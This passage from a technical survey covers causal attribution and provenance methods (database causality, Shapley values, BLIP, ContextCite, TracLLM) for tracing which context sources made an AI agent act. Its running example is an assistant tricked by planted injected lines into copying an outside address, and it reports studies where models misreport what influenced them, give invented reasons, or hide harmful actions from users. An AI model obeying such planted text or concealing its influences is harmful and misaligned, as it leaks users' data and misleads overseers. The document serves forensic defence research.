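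Now suppose the supplier email E, which contains the complete instruction, is also present, so the rule is U ∧ (E ∨ (X ∧ Y)). E, X and Y each have responsibility 1/2, because E becomes decisive when X is removed, and X and Y each become decisive when E is removed. This seems to understate the role of E, which is sufficient with the request alone. *Quantifying Causal Effects on Query Answering in Databases* (2016) objects to responsibility on these grounds, and *Score-Based Explanations in Data Management and Machine Learning* (2020) describes a database of links between points where every link has responsibility 1/3, even though one link connects the start directly to the end.

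An alternative proposed in 2016 is the causal effect, which is the difference in how often the result appears with and without an item when each of the other items is kept or removed with equal probability. With U as background, E raises the chance of the copy line from 1/4 to 1, an effect of 3/4, while X and Y have an effect of 1/4 each. The Shapley values, also with U as background, are 2/3 for E and 1/6 each for X and Y. Both scores rank the complete instruction, E, above its fragments, X and Y.

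### When one source acts before another

Two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. As with overdetermination, the bottle would have broken even if Suzy hadn't thrown. But most people would say that Suzy, not Billy, broke it. Philosophers call this preemption.

The same thing could have happened in the office. The stored note N was in the context from the start, and E arrived only when the assistant opened the mail. Suppose the log shows that the assistant wrote a plan containing the outside address before it opened the mail, and that E would have added the address only if it had been missing. Let $p_N$ stand for "N put the address in the plan" and $p_E$ for "E put it there". Then

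$$p_N = N, \qquad p_E = E \land \lnot p_N, \qquad \text{copy} = U \land (p_N \lor p_E).$$

Halpern's modified definition allows an investigator to hold other variables at the values they actually had, but not to change them. In the actual run E added nothing, so $p_E$ was false. If the investigator holds $p_E$ false and removes N, the address disappears, so N is a cause. Removing E does not make the address disappear, whichever variables are held fixed, so E is not a cause. Under Chockler and Halpern's scoring, which uses the older definition, Suzy and N each have responsibility 1/2, and Billy and E each have 0.

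Without the intermediate variables, the modified definition treats E and N together as one cause, each of them as part of a cause, and U as a cause on its own. These two causes are also the two smallest deletions that remove the address, which makes this version convenient for cleanup. Halpern does not claim to have found the right definition and thinks one can at most show that a definition is useful. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) adopts the modified version and uses overdetermination and preemption as its two main test patterns.

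Substituting the equations into each other reduces the preemption story to U ∧ (E ∨ N), the rule from before. Meliou, Gatterbauer and colleagues (2009), in *Why So? or Why No?*, make this point with an example of two throwers. The formulas A ∨ B and A ∨ (¬A ∧ B) are logically equivalent, yet Bob's throw is a cause only in the model for the first. Removing sources and checking the final email can't distinguish preemption from overdetermination, because the results are identical. An investigator needs evidence about what happened in between, such as the plan in the log. If both planted lines were in the context before the assistant wrote anything, the log may contain no such evidence.

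### Causes and minimal sufficient sets

For monotone queries, where adding input never removes an output, a source is an actual cause under Meliou and colleagues' definition exactly when it belongs to a minimal sufficient set. If a source belongs to such a set, the action still occurs after everything outside the set is removed, and it stops if the source is removed too. Conversely, if a source is decisive after some removals, the sources that remain are enough to produce the action, so they contain a minimal sufficient set. That set must include the source, because otherwise the action would still occur without it.

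Causes therefore depend only on what the assistant does with each combination of sources, so an investigator could in principle find them all by rerunning the assistant with every combination.

The equivalence fails when a source can prevent an action, as the security notice W does. If the context contains both W and the message T that withdraws it, removing T restores the ban and stops the leak, so T passes the but-for test. But U and E are enough for the leak without W or T, so T belongs to no minimal sufficient set. *Responsibility Measures for Conjunctive Queries with Negation* (2026) defines substitutes for minimal sufficient sets in such cases and extends the scores that add up weights across sets to these substitutes.

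### How hard the calculations are

Meliou and colleagues prove that, for a fixed conjunctive query (one built from joins, selections and projections), a computer can find all causes in time polynomial in the size of the database. An ordinary database query can do this by computing the minimal sufficient sets and returning every row that belongs to one. The problem is NP-complete for arbitrary logical formulas, and *Query-Answer Causality in Databases* (Salimi and Bertossi, 2015) shows that it is also NP-complete for recursive queries.

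Responsibility is harder to compute because it requires the smallest contingency set. For some queries, an algorithm can find this set using a network in which each path is a way of deriving the result and each suspect row is a link that can be cut. It protects one path through the row of interest and finds the fewest links that must be cut to break every path that avoids the row. It then repeats this for the row's other paths, keeping the smallest cut. This works if the tables can be lined up so that every shared column appears in neighbouring tables. It fails for three tables joined in a triangle, where the first shares a column with the second, the second with the third and the third with the first, and computing responsibility for that query is NP-hard.

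The 2010 paper claimed an exact boundary between easy and hard queries among those that use each table at most once. Freire, Gatterbauer and colleagues (2015), in *A Characterization of the Complexity of Resilience and Responsibility*, found that this boundary put some hard queries on the easy side, and corrected it. They also studied resilience, the smallest number of deletions that undoes a result, and proved that it is easy to compute for more queries than responsibility is. The copy line has a resilience of 1, or 2 if the user's request has to stay. Working out how to stop a leak may therefore be easier than ranking its causes.

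Exact Shapley values are intractable even for some simple queries, but Livshits and colleagues show that random sampling approximates them well. Sampling also transfers best to agents, because it only requires testing combinations of sources, while the fast exact methods need the query itself.

### Recording what an output depends on

In *Provenance as Dependency Analysis*, Cheney, Ahmed and Acar (2007) propose that provenance should show which parts of an output could change if a part of the input changed. In their example, a biology database reports a negative average weight for a group of proteins because somebody entered one weight as −700. The average depends on the weights and on the identifiers used to match the tables, but not on the proteins' names, so anyone looking for the mistake can ignore the names.

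Every part of the input gets its own label, and operations pass labels on to their results. The labelling is dependency-correct if, whenever two inputs differ only in the part labelled $c$, the outputs and their labels differ only in parts labelled $c$. For example, a function might return $y$ if $x = 0$ and $x + 1$ otherwise. When $x$ is 0, the result must carry the labels of both inputs. When $x$ is 5, it must carry only the label of $x$, because changing $y$ alone could not affect it.

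The method covers negation and totals, which lineage and why-provenance handle badly. T, the message that withdraws the ban, gets a label because changing it changes the copy line. Overdetermination is harder to handle. If the assistant's rule is written as U ∧ (E ∨ N), the logical operators pass on every label, and the copy line gets all three. If it is written as "given U, copy if E is present, and otherwise copy if N is present", a run with all three sources gives the copy line only the labels of U and E. Both labellings are correct, because the labelled sources are enough to produce the address even if all the others change. But N, which the second labelling omits, is an actual cause. If an investigator ruled it out because it had no label and deleted only E, the assistant could leak the address again.

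No program can find the smallest correct set of labels for every query, because it would have to decide whether an arbitrary query always returns the same answer. Cheney, Ahmed and Acar therefore accept sets of labels that may be larger than necessary. For a language model, that again means labelling everything, because the definition allows any change to a source, and someone could change even the directory entry D into an order to copy nobody.

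### What to put in a source's place

Deleting a source is only one way to change it. Halpern's but-for clause requires that some alternative value would have prevented the outcome, but doesn't specify which. A match is either dropped or not, but an email could have contained any text. Suppose E was the week's only supplier email and contained real prices as well as the planted line, and the stored note N is still present.

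| What replaces E | What the assistant does | Is E decisive? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Finds nothing to summarise and sends no email | Yes |
| A neutral text of the same length, with no prices | May send an empty summary with the copy line, or ask the user what to do | Unclear |
| The same email without the planted line | Sends the summary and copies the address because of N | No |
| An email that forbids outside copies | Writes to the manager alone | Yes |

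Deleting the whole email tests whether the assistant needed it at all, which it did, for the prices. Testing whether the planted line made a difference requires replacing the email with a copy that lacks only that line. *AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of replacement in a defence that checks an agent's next action before carrying it out. The defence restores the agent's saved state, keeps the user's request unchanged, strips instructions from the suspect content while keeping its facts, and checks whether the model still proposes the same action. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks and attacks, none of the attacks succeeded, and the defence raised false alarms in 2% to 5% of harmless cases.

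Halpern and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock suggested ignoring hypothetical situations that are less normal than what actually happened, which is a reason to prefer a benign version. A supplier email without a planted line is more normal than one with it, but a supplier email that lays down rules about copying is not. Still, somebody has to decide which sentences to strip out, and a supplier may have a legitimate reason to ask for a copy. A benign replacement also doesn't solve overdetermination, because the address stays if the investigator cleans E but leaves N unchanged.

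Researchers who replace an agent's steps rather than its sources must also choose what to replace them with. *CausalFlow* (2026) has a language model write several minimally edited corrections of a step and reruns everything after it, which tests whether a better step would have prevented the failure. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) has the agent's own model take the step again and measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts, which tests whether the original choice mattered.

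*ReplayRCA* (2026) adds a placebo control. It runs the agent five times from a replaced action and five times from the original action, then compares the results. Without the control, random variation between runs could be mistaken for an effect of the replacement. For example, if a real assistant obeys a planted line in 60% of runs, the address will be missing from the other 40% even when nobody has removed anything.

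## The smallest part of the context that reproduces an output

When a language model replaces a database query, there are no known operators to carry annotations from input to output, so lineage, how-provenance and where-provenance have no direct counterpart. Minimal sufficient sets still apply, because an investigator can test for them by removing parts of the context and rerunning the model.

One approach is to keep the model out of the part that needs tracing. *PAGR* (Wang and Wu, 2026), a theoretical design for systems that look up facts for a language model, attaches semiring annotations to every fact that positive rules derive from the stored ones. The language model may suggest where to look and put the results into words, but nothing it proposes counts as certified. Provenance is then exact up to the point where the model starts reading, but an agent makes its decisions after that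 point.

Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026), in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, present the fullest adaptation of database provenance to language models themselves. They work with journalists who use a model to extract officers' names from police use-of-force records, which cover about 3,500 cases and 1.5 million pages. When the model returns a name from a 35-page file, a journalist wants to see the few sentences that account for it.

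### Sets that reproduce an answer

Take a text $T$ made of sentences, a question $Q$ and a model $L$ that gives the answer $A = L(T, Q)$. Write $\approx$ for two answers with the same wording or the same meaning, such as "2012" and "year 2012". Lin and colleagues let a language model judge sameness of meaning, and such judges were right about 94% of the time on 2,000 labelled pairs. A selection $P$ of sentences, kept in their original order, is then

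- a *verifiable provenance* if $L(P, Q) \approx A$;
- a *minimal* provenance if, in addition, $L(P \setminus \{s\}, Q) \not\approx A$ for every sentence $s$ in $P$;
- a *strictly minimal* provenance if, in addition, $L(P', Q) \not\approx A$ for every smaller selection $P'$ inside $P$.

A minimal provenance is a minimal sufficient set made of sentences instead of database rows. A set is minimal if removing any one item loses the answer, and strictly minimal if no proper subset gives the answer. Database theory doesn't need the stricter definition because positive queries are monotone, so if a proper subset of $P$ were enough, $P$ with some row removed would be enough too. This need not hold for language models. Lin and colleagues give the example of a four-sentence text where only $\{s_1\}$, $\{s_1, s_2, s_3\}$ and the whole text produce the answer. Dropping any one sentence from $\{s_1, s_2,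 s_3\}$ loses the answer, so that set is minimal even though $s_1$ alone is enough. A program that deletes one sentence at a time stops at those three sentences. Even a strictly minimal set need not be the shortest in the text, since a single sentence elsewhere may also give the answer.

They therefore define two kinds of monotonicity for a task, which consists of a question, a text and a model. A task is strongly monotone if every selection that contains a provenance is itself a provenance. It is weakly monotone if, starting from any provenance, one can add the missing sentences one at a time in some order that preserves the answer at every step. The four-sentence task is not weakly monotone because no pair of sentences gives the answer. If $\{s_1, s_2\}$ also gave the answer, the task would be weakly monotone, and deleting sentences one at a time could reach $\{s_1\}$.

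Their main theorem on this point holds that in a weakly monotone task every minimal provenance is strictly minimal. The proof supposes that a minimal provenance $P$ contains a smaller one and climbs from the smaller one to $P$. The last stop before $P$ would be $P$ with one sentence missing, which contradicts minimality. But the definition only promises a climb to the full text, and this may go around $P$. Suppose the text is $\{a, b, c, d\}$ and the selections that work are

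$$\{a\},\quad \{a, d\},\quad \{a, b, d\},\quad \{a, b, c\},\quad \{a, b, c, d\}.$$

The task is weakly monotone, since $\{a\}$ can grow through $\{a, d\}$ and $\{a, b, d\}$. But $\{a, b, c\}$ is minimal even though it contains $\{a\}$. A program that tries deletions from the end of the text removes $d$ first and gets stuck at $\{a, b, c\}$. The theorem does hold for strongly monotone tasks, and also if the definition requires that every provenance can grow in this way into any other provenance that contains it.

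Lin and colleagues measured how monotone real tasks are, using questions about scientific papers and Wikipedia articles. For each question, they found one minimal provenance, drew 100 random larger selections containing it, and counted how many gave the same answer. The average was 94.0% with GPT-4o, 90.7% with GPT-4o mini and 88.0% with Gemini 2 Flash. They report these averages as the share of tasks that are strongly monotone, but a task is strongly monotone only if every larger selection gives the same answer, and an average over samples can't show that. To test weak monotonicity, they searched for a chain from the minimal provenance up to the full text, stopping after 500 runs. They found one in 97% to 99% of tasks.

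They also asked each question 50 times, with the software always picking the most probable token. Depending on the model and the collection, 93% to 99% of runs gave the most common answer word for word, and 97% to 99.8% gave an answer with the same meaning. All three models date from 2024 or early 2025 and are much older than those in use today.

### Pruning and refining

Trying every selection from $n$ sentences would take $2^n$ runs. Deleting one sentence at a time takes far fewer, but on papers of about 9,000 tokens it took over two hours and cost more than 100 times as much as answering the question. Lin and colleagues' program, BLIP, reduces the cost by working in two phases.

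The pruning phase cuts the text into 20 equal blocks and ranks them by how closely they match the question and answer. It then looks for the shortest list of top-ranked blocks that reproduces the answer. It can add blocks one at a time, or it can use binary search, which tries half the list and then halves the remaining range after each result. If the answer needs the top $k$ blocks, adding them one at a time means that the model reads

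$$1 + 2 + \dots + k = \frac{k(k+1)}{2}$$

blocks in total. Binary search over $m$ blocks reads between $m - 1$ and $m \log_2 m - m + 1$, which for 20 blocks is between 19 and about 67. Adding blocks is therefore sure to be cheaper up to $k = 5$ and sure to be dearer from $k = 12$. BLIP starts by adding blocks and switches to binary search after about eight.

The refining phase deletes the remaining sentences one at a time, starting at the end, and restores a sentence if deleting it changes the answer. A faster version deletes one sentence, then two, then four, and returns to one whenever the answer changes. Both versions repeat the pass until no more sentences can be deleted, because deleting some sentences may make others unnecessary. Starting at the end saves money because successive prompts then begin with the same text, and providers charge two to four times less for text the model has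 just processed. The result is minimal for any task, monotone or not, because the final pass tests every remaining sentence.

On five collections of questions, the recommended version returned between 3% and 11% of the text. It took 4 to 10 seconds and cost 1.1 to 1.4 times as much as answering the question. BLIP's selections always reproduce the answer, but only because the program runs the model on each candidate before accepting it. Even when retrieval by similarity selected 10% of the text, GPT-4o gave the same answer in only 49% to 78% of cases. Lin and colleagues also tested 200 questions about tables for which the correct rows were known. BLIP found exactly those rows in 96% to 100% of cases. Retrieval did so in 32% to 68%, although it was given the number of rows to pick.

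### Asking the model for its sources

A simpler method is to ask the model what it used. Lin and colleagues numbered the sentences, showed the model the question and its answer, and asked which sentences had contributed. The listed sentences were enough to reproduce the answer in about 74% of cases for GPT-4o, 65% for GPT-4o mini and 53% for Gemini 2 Flash.

Even a passage that passes this test may have played no part in the original answer. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) distinguishes a correct citation, which supports the answer, from a faithful one, which identifies a document the answer depended on. For example, a model can name the capital of Germany from its training data and then cite a document that contains the same answer.

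Khan and Bhuyan (2026) show in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* that copying a few words of a model's answer into another document can change which source the model cites. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about Ledger. When they copied four words of that answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, although the Ledger article was still in the context. This happened for 14% to 15% of cited sentences on two sets of Wikipedia-based questions, 9% on a third, and 3% on a collection of web pages. Three search agents trained from the same model with rewards for correct answers did no better. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026), which examines a model's internal activity, likewise finds that citation decisions rely heavily on shallow cues such as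 matching names.

The newest models are also poor at reporting what influenced them. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) gave eleven leading models questions along with a user's suggested answer. They counted a suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer after seeing it, but gave that answer at most once in four tries without it. Each model had to end its response with a line naming any information the answer depended on. Claude Opus 5.5 named the suggestion in 10% of influential cases, GPT-6.1-sol in 17% and GPT-5.5 in 55%. But GPT-5.5 also named 23% of the suggestions that had made no difference.

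Zhou and colleagues improved this by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on its own responses, after correcting the final line of each to match the reruns. The model's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on influential and non-influential suggestions, rose from 0.49 to 0.86. Guessing would give 0.50. Training the model to acknowledge suggestions in its reasoning instead gave 0.74 in the reasoning but left the final answer at 0.50. They still treat rerunning the model without each piece of information as the reference standard.

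That standard is the but-for test, which fails when more than one source is enough to produce the output. An office assistant that met it perfectly would credit neither the supplier email E nor the stored note N for the copy line, because removing either one alone would leave the line in place.

Written reasoning gives an investigator more evidence, but it is also unreliable. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) put hints into multiple-choice questions and tested twelve open-weight reasoning models. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged it in 40% to 90% of cases, depending on the model. Earlier tests had found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the thinking texts but only 28.6% of the answers, so an investigator who has only the answers would miss most of them.

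The reasoning may also have little to do with the conclusion. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compares cases in which a model gave opposite answers to the same question. The reasoning was almost as similar as when the answers agreed, and only the final attribution changed. GPT-4o was the only clear exception. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted a hint that led DeepSeek-R1 to leave Einstein out of a list. When they asked about the omission, the model gave respectable but invented reasons, and in one run it wrote in its reasoning that it could not reveal the real one.

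An agent may act without giving any explanation to check. In *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents*, Pandey (2026) gave agents built on three open-weight models a stored memory and a set of company procedures that contradicted each other. The agents wrote no text in 98.8% of the runs where they acted through a tool call, and they disclosed nothing about the conflict in 89% of all runs. Attackers can also aim to keep an agent from disclosing what it did. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a competition in which participants got agents to take harmful actions while the reply to the user showed no sign of them.

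### From answers to actions

A selection that reproduces an answer can still be a bad explanation. Lin and colleagues call a provenance unstable when the kind of question makes it meaningless. If a model averages the numbers 1 to 5, the number 3 alone gives the same result, so {3} is a minimal provenance, but it doesn't explain the average. Questions with negation, or with conditions on a total, cause similar problems. Lin and colleagues call a provenance spurious when the question is suitable but the model misjudges a selection, for example by failing to answer from the passage that contains the answer.

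A selection can also reproduce the output by coincidence. A model asked when a paper was published may give the right year from a bibliography entry for a different paper. Lin and colleagues rely on a person to reject such a selection and ask for another.

All their tests concern answers to questions, so applying the results to an agent's actions is an inference. Actions are easier to compare in one respect, because software can check whether two recipient addresses match exactly, without a model judging whether they mean the same thing. But agents' outputs are often sampled randomly, and if a planted line works only 60% of the time, there is no definite set of sources that reproduces the action. An investigator would have to run each selection several times and choose a threshold, as Zhou and colleagues do with their four reruns.

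Decisions may also be less monotone than answers. In *Reading Too Much into Context*, Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) gave models 24 everyday organisational choices between a more and a less cautious option, with and without a passage reporting good or bad experiences. GPT-5.6 Sol chose the less cautious option about 50% of the time without a passage and 0.5% of the time after reading about failures. Claude Opus 4.7 shifted by about 40 percentage points in either direction. An output that occurs in a small context can therefore disappear when someone adds ordinary text with no instructions. Order can matter too. Pandey found that, in factual and procedural conflicts, agents followed the company's procedures more often when the procedures were closer to the task, and deleting a source moves the remaining ones closer together.

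### Two planted lines and one minimal set

Suppose the office assistant's context includes the user's request U, the supplier email E and a stored note N, and the assistant copies the outside address exactly when U ∧ (E ∨ N) is true. An investigator runs BLIP on whole sources instead of sentences. If BLIP ranks U and E highest, it finds that together they reproduce the copy line and that both are needed, so it returns {U, E} without ever testing N. The investigator deletes the email, but the next week the note makes the assistant leak another summary.

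The order of the search determines which planted line it finds. If refining starts from the whole context in order of arrival (U, N, E, D), it deletes the directory entry D, then the email E, and ends with {U, N}, so the search misses the email.

The investigator therefore needs several minimal sets. BLIP can look for them by splitting the context in half and running the model on each part. Lin and colleagues always keep the question in the prompt, so U stays in place here too. The remaining sources N, E and D split into {N, E} and {D}. Only {N, E} reproduces the copy line, and when BLIP splits it again, N and E each reproduce the line alone. In their experiments, asking for up to five sets raised the cost from about 1.3 to 1.8 times that of answering the question. When a part of the context reproduces the output but neither of its halves does, BLIP returns one set from that part and stops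 searching it, so it can miss other sets that span both halves.

For monotone tasks, a slower search finds every minimal set. The investigator removes one member of a set already found, searches what is left, and repeats this for each member of each new set. If the first set is {U, E}, removing U leaves nothing that produces the copy line. When E is removed instead, the search finds {U, N}, and removing N as well makes the address disappear. If fifty emails contained the planted line, this would take about fifty searches.

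### A planted text that suspends a rule

Now suppose that the company's instructions contain a rule R forbidding copies to outside addresses, and that a web page contains a planted text X declaring R suspended. The email E still asks for the copy, and there is no stored note. The assistant obeys R unless it has read X:

$$\text{copy} = U \land E \land (\lnot R \lor X).$$

This has the same structure as the security notice and its withdrawal, except that the attacker now writes the withdrawal. Nothing happens unless both U and E are present, which leaves four cases.

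| Sources present | Does the assistant copy the address? |
|---|---|
| U, E | Yes |
| U, E, X | Yes |
| U, E, R | No |
| U, E, R, X (the actual run) | Yes |

The only minimal set, {U, E}, is also strictly minimal, so even a perfect search leaves out X. Yet removing X alone would have stopped the leak. {U, E} shows how the leak could have happened in a context without the rule.

Weak monotonicity gives no warning, because the task has it. Starting from {U, E}, one can add X and then R, and the assistant copies the address at every step. The task isn't strongly monotone, since {U, E, R} fails, but the sampling test would hardly show this. In a long context full of irrelevant sources, a larger selection fails only if it includes R and leaves out X. If the selection includes a share $p$ of the other sources, the chance of this is about $p(1-p)$. Lin and colleagues drew the sizes uniformly, so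 the average chance is

$$\int_0^1 p(1-p)\,dp = \frac{1}{6}.$$

The task would score about 83%. If a third of all tasks had this structure and the rest were perfectly monotone, the overall average would still be 94%, the figure for GPT-4o.

BLIP may restore X after a failed deletion and still delete it later. Suppose refining starts with the whole context in the order R, U, E, X. Deleting X makes the copy line disappear, so BLIP puts X back. E and U also have to stay, but R can be deleted, and on the next pass X can be too. A log of the failed deletions would show the role of X, but the final set doesn't include it. The investigator can also remove each source on its own from the full context, which takes four runs here and finds X whatever the order of the sources. This fails if the attacker has planted two texts that each declare the rule suspended, because removing one leaves the other.

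Keeping R in place throughout the search solves both versions of the problem. U and E are then no longer enough, and the minimal set becomes {U, E, X}. If there are two such texts, X₁ and X₂, the minimal sets are {U, E, X₁} and {U, E, X₂}, and a search for several sets can find both. But the investigator must decide before the search which parts of the context are rules, much as the definition of actual causes requires a division into suspects and background. This is easy for a rule in the company's instructions, but harder for one that the user mentioned in passing weeks ago and that the memory software retrieved along with other notes.

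## Scoring the parts of a context by their effect on an output

Context attribution gives every source in a context a score that should reflect how much that source affected a particular output, whereas a search for minimal sufficient sets only determines whether each source belongs to such a set. With scores, an investigator can rank hundreds of passages and read the highest-scoring ones first.

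In *CONTEXTCITE*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) set out the task of scoring each source in a context by how much it caused an output. A sentence that the model misread can still get a high score, because the score doesn't measure whether the sentence supports the output. They test a score by deleting the source and checking how much less probable the output becomes.

### Random deletions and a straight-line fit

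Their method, ContextCite, divides the context into $d$ sources, usually sentences, and gives each one a switch that is 1 if the source stays and 0 if it goes. Let $C_v$ be the context that remains under a setting $v$ of the switches, $Q$ the user's query, which always stays, and $R$ the original output. The quantity of interest is

$$f(v) = P(R \mid C_v, Q).$$

The software feeds $R$ back into the model and multiplies the probabilities the model assigns to $R$'s tokens, without generating anything new. If a planted line works on only 60% of runs, this appears directly as a probability, so the software doesn't need to sample the same context repeatedly.

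ContextCite flips a coin for every source, deletes the ones that come up 0, records $f(v)$ and repeats this $n$ times. It then looks for weights that predict the results:

$$(\hat w, \hat b) = \arg\min_{w,\,b} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big( \operatorname{logit} f(v_i) - b - \sum_{j=1}^{d} w_j v_{ij} \Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{d} |w_j|.$$

Here $\operatorname{logit} p = \log \frac{p}{1-p}$, which maps the range from 0 to 1 onto the whole number line. The term with $\lambda$ penalises large weights and pushes most weights to exactly zero. The weight $\hat w_j$ is the score of source $j$. A simple model that stands in for a complicated one is called a surrogate model. Researchers had already used the same method to estimate the effects of training examples.

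The penalty reduces the number of runs the method needs. Fitting 98 unknown weights would normally take at least 98 runs, but if only $k$ of the $d$ sources matter, the number required grows roughly with $k \log d$. For a text of 98 sentences about Antarctica, 32 runs were enough. The runs can proceed in parallel, and the same runs can be used to score the sources for every part of the output. This is useful for tool calls, because an investigator can score the sources separately for each field of `send_email`, using the probability of that field given the part of the call that comes before it.

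Cohen-Wang and colleagues measure the quality of scores in two ways. The top-$k$ drop is the fall in the output's log-probability after deletion of the $k$ highest-scoring sources:

$$\log P(R \mid C, Q) - \log P(R \mid C \text{ without the top } k, Q).$$

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) is the rank correlation, across random deletions of sources, between the summed scores of the sources that remain and the output's actual probability. An LDS of 1 means that the summed scores put all the deletions in the right order.

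On both measures, ContextCite with 32 runs matched or beat the alternatives, which included scoring by similarity of meaning and deleting one sentence at a time. The tests used news summaries and two sets of questions, with the small open models Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tested ContextCite on planted instructions. It ranked the planted sentence first for 90% of 20 hand-written attacks on Phi-3-mini, 85% of about 20 program-optimised attacks, and 90 of 91 optimised attacks on Llama-3-8B. Their summary figure of more than 95% matches only the last group.

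In one of the failures, planted text was meant to make the model refuse to summarise an article about Tupper Lake, a town in New York, and the model did refuse. ContextCite gave the top score to a different sentence, about a war protester who set himself on fire. The test counted this as an error, but ContextCite was probably correct, because the model refused to summarise the article even without the planted text.

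### What the fit hides and what it finds

For the office assistant's copy line, we can work out the scores exactly. The assistant copies the outside address when the user's request U is present with the supplier email E or the stored note N. Suppose each source stays with probability 1/2, and fit a straight line, without a penalty, to the yes-or-no outcome. Each weight is then the difference between how often the address appears with the source and without it, which is the causal effect that researchers proposed for databases in 2016. For U this is 3/4 − 0 = 3/4. For E it is 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4, and the same for N. The directory entry D gets 0. The fitted line is

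$$-\tfrac14 + \tfrac34 U + \tfrac14 E + \tfrac14 N.$$

| Sources kept | Address appears | Fitted value |
|---|---|---|
| U, E, N | 1 | 1 |
| U, E | 1 | 3/4 |
| U, N | 1 | 3/4 |
| U | 0 | 1/2 |

The fitted line accounts for 73% of the variation in the outcome, but it wrongly predicts that deleting E makes the leak somewhat less likely and that deleting both planted lines leaves an even chance of a leak. Deleting E actually changes nothing, and deleting both planted lines prevents the leak.

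ContextCite never removes the query. If we treat U as the query, E and N each score 1/2. A different assistant might copy the address only if it has read both E and N, because the attacker has split the instruction between them.

| Sources kept besides U | Either is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| E, N | Copies | Copies |
| E | Copies | Does not copy |
| N | Copies | Does not copy |
| Neither | Does not copy | Does not copy |
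| Score of E and of N | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |

The two cases get identical scores. They differ only in the constant $b$, which is 1/4 in one and −1/4 in the other, and ContextCite returns only the weights. Using the logit doesn't help, because with two possible outcomes it only rescales the scores. The LDS is also the same, at 0.82. But the difference matters to the person cleaning up, because deleting the email stops the second assistant from leaking but not the first. The top-$k$ drop does distinguish the two cases, so an investigator who finds two high-scoring sources should delete each one alone before interpreting the scores.

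Repetition makes this problem worse. If any one of $k$ planted lines is enough to produce the address, each line makes a difference only when the coin flips have removed all the others, so its score is $1/2^{k-1}$. With five lines, that is 1/16. All five are missing in one run out of 32 on average, and there is about a 36% chance that this never happens in 32 runs. In that case, the address appears in every run and every source scores zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect the linear fit to fail when many sources carry the same information, and they suggest holding out a few deletions to check it.

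The scores do better on a case that defeats the search for minimal sets. When the planted page X suspends the company's rule R against outside copies, the only minimal sufficient set, {U, E}, omits X. With U fixed, the fit gives

$$E: \tfrac34, \qquad X: \tfrac14, \qquad R: -\tfrac14.$$

X has a positive score because it makes the leak more likely, and R has a negative score because it makes the leak less likely. If the attacker plants two such pages, removing just one of them from the full context shows no effect, but random deletion still gives each page a score of 1/8.

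### Searching a long context by halves

Scoring each passage in a long context with separate runs is too expensive. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) narrows the search by scoring groups of passages. It splits the context into halves, then splits those, until it has more than $K$ groups. It then keeps the $K$ groups with the highest scores, halves them, and repeats until each group is a single passage. With 200 passages and $K = 5$, it starts with eight groups of 25 and finishes in six rounds, scoring at most ten groups in each.

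The group scores can come from any existing method. By default, TracLLM combines three. It estimates the Shapley value by adding groups in random orders, measures how well each group alone reproduces the output, and measures how much the output's probability falls when the group is removed. Each passage keeps the highest of its three scores. For the Shapley estimate, TracLLM averages only the top 20% of a group's contributions, because the second half of a split instruction contributes only after the first half has been added, and averaging over all orders would dilute its score.

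Wang and colleagues prove that, when $K$ is at least the number of planted passages, the search can't miss a planted passage if any one of them is enough to produce the output or if the output needs all of them. This is because, in both cases, a group has a positive Shapley value if it contains a planted passage and a value of exactly zero if it doesn't, so at most $K$ groups have a positive value.

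The proof doesn't cover mixed cases, such as when E alone can cause the leak and X and Y can also cause it together. If E and X are in the same group, that group produces the output on its own, so the group with Y adds nothing and scores zero. The search may then drop Y's group along with the irrelevant ones. To handle incomplete results, TracLLM can delete the passages it found, check whether the output persists, and search again if it does. Deleting E leaves X and Y to cause the leak, so a second search would find them.

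For their forensic tests, Wang and colleagues took 100 documents from each of three collections, with an average length of 10,600 to 18,400 words. They inserted an instruction to give a certain wrong answer into each document at five random places, then cut the text into 100-word passages. Each method had to name five passages. With Llama-3.1-8B, 94% to 98% of the passages TracLLM named contained planted text. It found 77% to 84% of all the passages with planted text. It could not have found them all, because some instructions straddled two passages, which left more than five to find. Each trace took six to eleven minutes.

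When passages were deleted one at a time, only 17% to 21% of the passages chosen contained planted text. The but-for test fails here because the other four copies keep the wrong answer in place. Testing each passage alone was as accurate as TracLLM and took about five seconds, but it depends on one passage being enough to produce the answer. When two planted passages had to work together, it found 14% of them, while TracLLM found 95%.

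Wang and colleagues then inserted three instructions instead of five and deleted the five passages that TracLLM ranked highest. The attack's success rate fell from 77–96% to at most 3%. They ran a similar test on an agent that handles health records and draws on 50 stored experiences, three of them planted. Deleting the five that TracLLM ranked highest cut the attacks' success rate from 74–93% to at most 7%.

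### Reading attention weights

Deletion methods run the model many times because they treat it as a closed box. Anyone who has the weights can look inside during a single run. The usual place to look is attention, the mechanism by which a language model combines information from different tokens. For each token, an attention head computes a weight for every earlier token,

$$\alpha_j = \frac{\exp(q \cdot h_j / \sqrt{m})}{\sum_i \exp(q \cdot h_i / \sqrt{m})},$$

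where $q$ is a vector that belongs to the current token, $h_j$ is one that belongs to token $j$, and $m$ is their length. The weights add up to 1 and determine how much of each earlier token's information the head passes on. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so a single pair of tokens has 1,024 weights.

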